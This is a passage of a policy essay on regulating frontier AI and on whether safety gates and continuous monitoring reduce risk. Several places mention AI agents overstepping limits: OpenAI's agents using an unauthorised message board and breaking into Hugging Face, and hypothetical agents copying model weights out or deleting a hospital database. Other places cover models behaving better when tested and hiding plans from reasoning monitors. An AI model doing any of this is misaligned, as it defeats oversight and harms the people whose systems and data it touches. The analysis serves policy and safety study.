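New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies only to large developers of frontier models, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15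 days.

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to internal-use reports so that one report could satisfy California, New York and the EU Code. Shared rules save developers work, but any gap in those rules will exist in all three jurisdictions.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not require an audit. The Illinois auditors may catch a company that has broken its own framework if they can see the original test results. If they see only finished reports, they will find violations about as hard to detect as the public does.

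### Proposals for earlier gates

Researchers proposed stronger controls before any of these laws existed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that governments require developers to register and report their work, and considered licences for frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; online 2025) describes how rules for training runs could become stricter in three steps.

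Suppose a company wants to start pretraining a model on 1 March. If the law requires only notice, the company tells the government about the run and starts on time. If the law requires a risk assessment, the company must first submit something like a safety case, covering the model's expected abilities, security and plans for testing. If the law requires approval, the company cannot start until the regulator is satisfied. Governments already require approval for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

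Belfield argues that the burden would be small, because only a few companies carry out frontier runs, perhaps once or twice a year each, and they already plan them carefully. Governments could enforce the rules by denying advanced chips to companies that refuse to comply. He also proposes audits of large data centres to find secret runs, and a separate gate at release.

His scheme assumes, as he acknowledges, that progress will keep coming from ever larger training runs. That assumption is weaker now that so much progress comes from RL. If a rule covered only the largest pretraining runs, a company might need approval to train the base model but not to do the RL that makes it dangerous.

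During 2026, Anthropic's proposals shifted to earlier stages of a model's life cycle. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to stop or discourage companies from deploying a model that might well cause a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasted this with a proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block deployment.

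By November, Amodei wanted the law to cover training and internal use as well. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
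- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

These principles fall between the second and third of Belfield's steps. A company would have to assess a training run but would not normally need permission to start it, although the regulator could step in. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for such decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

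The wait would last about 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying out, and マイナビニュース reports that the responsible agency could extend it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes two options for the fifth principle. The law could limit the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, or it could forbid training and deployment above a set capability level without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option and would have an agency set the levels. This avoids writing a computing limit into law, but the agency would often have to judge a training run before anyone could test the finished model.

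Others have proposed much less regulation, or much more. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, from October 2025, would require developers to disclose their safety practices and leave the courts to deal with harm. It would not regulate development, and it would block several kinds of state AI law for three years. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

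### Would regulators be able to judge?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, sees the regulator as the weak point in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI, but not how to align the officials who could switch it off.

Officials may also lack the knowledge to use such a power well. The Institute for Security and Technology found in June that most of what a regime like OpenAI's would need, including defined thresholds and qualified assessors, did not yet exist. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, though he also thought moving too slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk.

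The Code's lead drafters thought the EU needed 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 to carry out the Act as a whole. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited experts from leading AI companies by hiring quickly and offering unusually high pay for government jobs. Governments can therefore acquire expertise if they are willing to pay for it, but they would still face a scientific problem. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so approving models one at a time could give reckless companies a "stamp of approval".

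This is a serious objection to approving a future model as safe. It matters less for a rule like SB 1047's, because inspectors can check whether a company's security and shutdown procedures work without knowing what the model will become.

### Who benefits from the rules?

Critics also suspect that large companies want regulation because it keeps competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. Le Pogam adds that rules that only companies with large legal teams can follow would protect companies already at the frontier.

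The thresholds partly address the concern about regulatory capture. A start-up with $20 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety framework in California. But if the EU's computing threshold stays fixed while computation gets cheaper, a rule designed for a few very large companies will gradually reach much smaller ones. The industry's conduct doesn't fully fit the capture theory either. According to a California Assembly analysis, TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues, according to UA.News, that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public.

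Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, an industry draft from October 2026, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. UA.News reports that after the draft leaked, an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. In his November essay, Amodei argues that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield companies from liability. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

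### Could companies comply only on paper?

A company can follow every reporting rule and still run unsafe projects. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that companies will submit one document to comply with the law and use another to make real decisions.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company has followed its framework. When a company redacts a report, it must explain why and keep the full version for five years. These rules may deter lies, but they do not stop a company from writing a framework vague enough to follow easily.

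Outside evaluators could help if companies could not pick lenient ones. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic's June framework would ban financial ties between evaluators and the developers they assess, and create a system to rate and assign evaluators. Anthropic presumably could not use Accenture as an evaluator under such a ban, because the two companies run a joint business group.

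### What about China?

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. Amodei would combine domestic rules with stricter export controls. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, and crack down on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

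Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the earlier example, where a new model let staff work 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delayed the next model by 20 days. Over three generations, these delays would add up to 60 days, or about a third of a six-month lead, if Chinese companies did not slow down too. Export controls might win back some of that time, but nobody can be sure how much.

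Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, objects by contrast that the proposed waits are too short and would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically. An agency able to extend the wait could respond to either problem, so the outcome would depend largely on how it used that power.

Congress may take up these proposals after Democrats gain control of both chambers in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

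## Do safety gates reduce risk, and what do they cost?

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of AI development with and without safety gates. The evidence consists of a few decisions that became public and several assessments of companies' written policies. This evidence is better at showing where gates are weak than how much harm they have prevented.

### What evidence would answer the question?

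A proper experiment would assign new models at random to development with or without gates, then count the serious incidents. If 10% of ungated models caused a serious incident and gates cut that to 5%, researchers would need about 435 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the industry produced 40 frontier models a year, the experiment would take nearly 22 years, and both the models and the gates would change during that time.

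It is more practical to estimate the quantities that determine whether a gate is worth its cost. Roughly, it is worth it if

p × d × H > C + s × D

where p is the chance that a model is dangerous, d is the chance that the gate stops a dangerous model, and H is the harm that such a model would have done. On the other side, C is the cost of reviewing one model, s is the share of all models that the gate stops, rightly or wrongly, and D is the cost of a delay.

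Suppose 10 models in 100 are dangerous. The gate stops 6 of them, along with 9 of the 90 safe ones. If a review costs £2 million and a delay £100 million, the gate costs an average of £17 million per model. It pays for itself if a dangerous model would do more than about £283 million of damage. (These figures are invented.)

If a dangerous model would cause a catastrophe costing £100 billion, the same gate would be worth having even if only one model in 3,000 were dangerous. People who disagree about gates therefore often disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous (p) and how much harm it would do (H), which nobody has measured. Developers can at least estimate the gate's detection rate (d) by planting flaws in models and counting how many the reviewers find. They could also ask a second team to re-examine the models the gate stopped and count how many were safe.

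### Why disclosed cases mislead

The same 100 models show why public cases are a poor guide.

| | Gate stops the model | Gate lets the model through |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 6 models. The company may announce this or quietly fix the fault | 4 models. Outsiders find out only if somebody notices the harm and traces it |
| Safe | 9 models. From outside, these look like successes | 81 models. There is nothing to report |

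The gate caught 60% of the dangerous models, but it could look perfect or useless depending on what becomes public. It would look perfect if the company announced all 15 stops and none of the four failures came to light, and useless if the company kept the stops quiet and three failures made the news. The table also leaves out some successes, such as when a team drops a risky tool from its plan because it expects the reviewers to refuse.

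Google DeepMind's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a rare public example of a safety gate succeeding, or coming close. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reports that the model stayed below the company's critical level for helping with cyberattacks but reached the lower alert threshold. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and introducing safeguards sooner. An early-warning test should prompt this kind of response, although nobody knows whether it prevented an attack.

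Other cases are harder to classify. In June 2026, Anthropic released its model Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. Anthropic's gate may have let a dangerous model through, or the government may have suspended a safe one. No one can observe what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it. The Hugging Face break-in is clearer evidence, but it mainly shows that a gate was missing, since OpenAI never meant to release the model.

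### What the scores for safety frameworks show

Outsiders see so few decisions that researchers have mostly assessed the policies meant to govern them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, taken from a risk management framework that draws on aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered the subject in moderate detail but with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment was exemplary.

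Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing policy on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Best of every policy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
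| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Companies described their gate procedures fairly well. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether development or deployment goes ahead. The companies were much worse at defining the standard a model has to meet. None scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Only four scored at least 50% for a clear commitment to stop if safeguards proved inadequate.

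The search for unknown risks was also among the weakest parts, with nine companies scoring zero and the rest no more than 10%. This matters because a gate can work as written and still miss a danger that nobody was looking for. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gaps have different causes. Companies could copy many good governance practices, such as internal audits and risk officers, from banks or airlines, but few have. There may not yet be a good method of risk analysis to copy. If that is right, pressure on companies could improve governance fairly quickly, but better risk limits will take research.

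The researchers took each policy at face value, so a low score does not prove that a company behaves badly. A careful company would score poorly if its policy were short. A detailed policy would score well even if the company were careless about following it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The scores also don't measure the quality of a process, so a company gets credit for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

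The scores also depend on the criteria. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's policy made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study's researchers worked at SaferAI and took their criteria from a framework by Campos and colleagues, which some of them had co-written. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

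### A later rating, and its limits

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies using a panel of seven experts. Anthropic received a B− for safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These last four companies had not published a framework.

The institute concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Its panel criticised four leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause, including the change to Anthropic's policy described earlier. It also found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety tests. The panel did its own grading, but SaferAI supplied the indicators for frameworks and much of the evidence. The two assessments therefore corroborate each other less than two separate investigations would.

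The index includes evidence about conduct as well as documents, but Future of Life Institute staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised message board for three weeks, which the panel could not have known. OpenAI scored highest for risk assessment, and in July its agents broke into Hugging Face. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

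Ratings can also penalise companies for being honest. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside tests related to internal use, and it admitted that the tests had finished only after a period of broad use by staff. A company that said nothing may have done the same or worse. An earlier panel had already described a persistent gap between published policies and actual practice in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), so silence is no reason to assume better work.

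### Can other industries supply the evidence?

Even the FCA's large dataset on technology changes could not show whether approval boards prevented failures, because the harder changes went to the boards. An AI company that sends only its riskiest models to a senior committee would have the same difficulty telling whether the committee prevents failures.

A success rate for staged approval in medicine or chemical engineering would not carry over to AI. A drug stays the same after approval, and a chemical plant has a known purpose and physical limits that inspectors can measure. An AI developer may change its model several times a year, and the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. These differences don't make staged approval useless for AI.

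Ziosi and colleagues divide the unsolved problems of AI risk management into those where science has no agreed answer, those where AI practice conflicts with established methods, and those where people know what to do but have not done it. Borrowing from other industries helps most with the last group. For example, a developer can copy the rule that auditors must be independent, but it can't learn from other industries how many hacking tasks a model must fail to count as safe.

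Failures in other industries are still useful warnings. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The lesson concerns people and incentives, so it also applies to AI companies, where a reviewer who relies on the training team's account can be misled in the same way.

### The case against gates

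A gate can create false confidence. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 models were dangerous, and the gate let four of those through. If passing leads the company to give each model three times as many users, those four could do more harm than all ten would have done without the gate. The Future of Life Institute's panel raised a related concern, warning of companies presenting their products as safer than others when the differences in the largest risks are marginal.

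Passing a safety gate can make a company overconfident about its model. The best response is to let each pass permit only a small increase in use, followed by another review, so that the company can never treat the model as simply "safe". The company should also publish the failures that its tests could have missed. These measures slow the gate but remove most of the reason for overconfidence.

Deadlines also put pressure on reviewers. Once a company has announced a launch, reviewers know that finding a fault will cost a great deal of money, and they may settle for a weaker safeguard or accept an ambiguous result. The same pressure would exist without a gate, and the company might then keep no record of its decision. A gate helps if the company sets the pass mark before seeing the results and announces a launch date only after the review. The institute's panel also wants OpenAI to end its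 executives' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. That would protect reviewers from some pressure, although executives could still choose who sits on the group.

Developers may also shape their work to stay below a threshold, which is sometimes what the gate is meant to achieve. For example, a company might remove dangerous biology papers from its training data so that the model cannot help with a weapon. But the threshold has failed if the company tests the model with poor tools and it scores 29%, just below a warning level of 30%.

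A company can also move the threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025, and that Grok 4's cyber ability exceeded those in the draft. Google DeepMind's policy had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". These changes don't prove bad faith, since early thresholds may be badly chosen, but neither company gave a clear reason. Secret tests, a margin for error and a public explanation of each change would make this kind of avoidance harder. Anthropic published long explanations when it removed its pause pledge, which shows that companies can explain such changes publicly.

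Strict rules at one stage can increase risk at another. Suppose a company must complete six weeks of outside testing before release but none before internal use. Its staff can use the model during those six weeks, and a stricter twelve-week release gate would double that period. The obvious remedy is to also require a check before internal use, and to base that requirement on what the model can access so that a company cannot avoid it by calling the work "research".

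If a careful company delays its model, some customers will use a rival's instead, and that rival may have no published safety framework. A gate at one company can't solve this problem, which requires common rules or agreements. When Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in the first half of 2026, their calls depended on competitors in several countries, including China, stopping under the same terms. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company promised to go first.

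If companies loosen their gates to keep up with rivals, the risk they accept can keep rising. Suppose two companies take turns setting their limits 20% above the risk the other currently takes. After each has revised its limit twice, the accepted risk has more than doubled, although neither took a large step. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in several frameworks that compare risk with competitors' models. A fixed upper limit would stop this escalation, but a company that adopted one would sometimes lose customers to a company without one.

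### What gates have cost so far

Developers have disclosed some of the time and staff that safety gates take. Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks, the longest delay any developer has reported. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with over 100 more to follow. If 100 people spent a year on this work, they could not spend that year making models more capable.

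Amodei thinks American developers lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Losing that much time with every model would be serious. But six weeks probably overstates how far the gate set Anthropic back, because smaller research projects continued and much of the time went on security that Anthropic would have needed anyway.

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and its monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computation needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, but GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December, so customers waited perhaps two months for an improved model.

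Safety gates may also make models less useful, in addition to delaying them. In *AI #197*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful than before in many ways. He did not blame safety work, and other changes in training could explain the decline. But if extra caution does make a model less useful, counting only the weeks of delay will miss the daily effect on customers.

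### Would continuous monitoring work better?

Continuous monitoring avoids much of the delay that gates cause, because work continues until something looks wrong. Whether it can replace a gate depends on the kind of failure. No controlled comparison of the two exists, but simple examples show where each is likely to fail.

Suppose an agent starts copying a two-terabyte file of model weights to an outside computer at one gigabyte a second, which would take about 33 minutes. If monitoring software raises an alert after 15 minutes and stops the job at once, the agent will have copied 45% of the file. If people take two and a half hours to stop it, as OpenAI's staff did in September 2026, the agent will have finished long before then. In this example, monitoring stops the copying in time only if the software is authorized to stop the job itself.

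If an agent deletes a hospital's database in ten seconds, even a very good monitor may be too late. A gate before the job could have confirmed that the agent had no permission to delete anything and that the hospital had a working backup. One of the institute's reviewers criticised reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The same criticism applies to monitoring when the damage is quick and permanent.

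A slow rise in ability creates the opposite problem, because there is no single event to detect. Suppose a model can complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks and improves by two percentage points a week. An alarm set to go off at a weekly jump of five points would never do so, yet after ten weeks the model would reach 30%, the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. A gate with a test every four weeks would detect that the model had reached this level at week 12, two weeks late.

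The company would still need a gate if it programmed the alarm to respond at 30% instead. Monitoring covers only a model's ordinary work, and a model used to fix spreadsheets may never show that it can break into a bank's computer systems. Somebody has to test for that ability deliberately, and the company then has to decide what the result permits, which is a gate even if the company calls it monitoring.

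Many frameworks leave the timing of such tests open. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for specifying how often they would test. Naver was an exception and promised to test every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold. The policies are no better at describing the alternative, watching for new kinds of risk after release, where nine companies scored 10% or less.

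Using both a safety gate and a monitor gives more protection, as long as they don't share a weakness. If both rely on the model's written reasoning, a model that leaves its plans out of that reasoning could get past both, so at least one of them should also check the model's network access and permissions.
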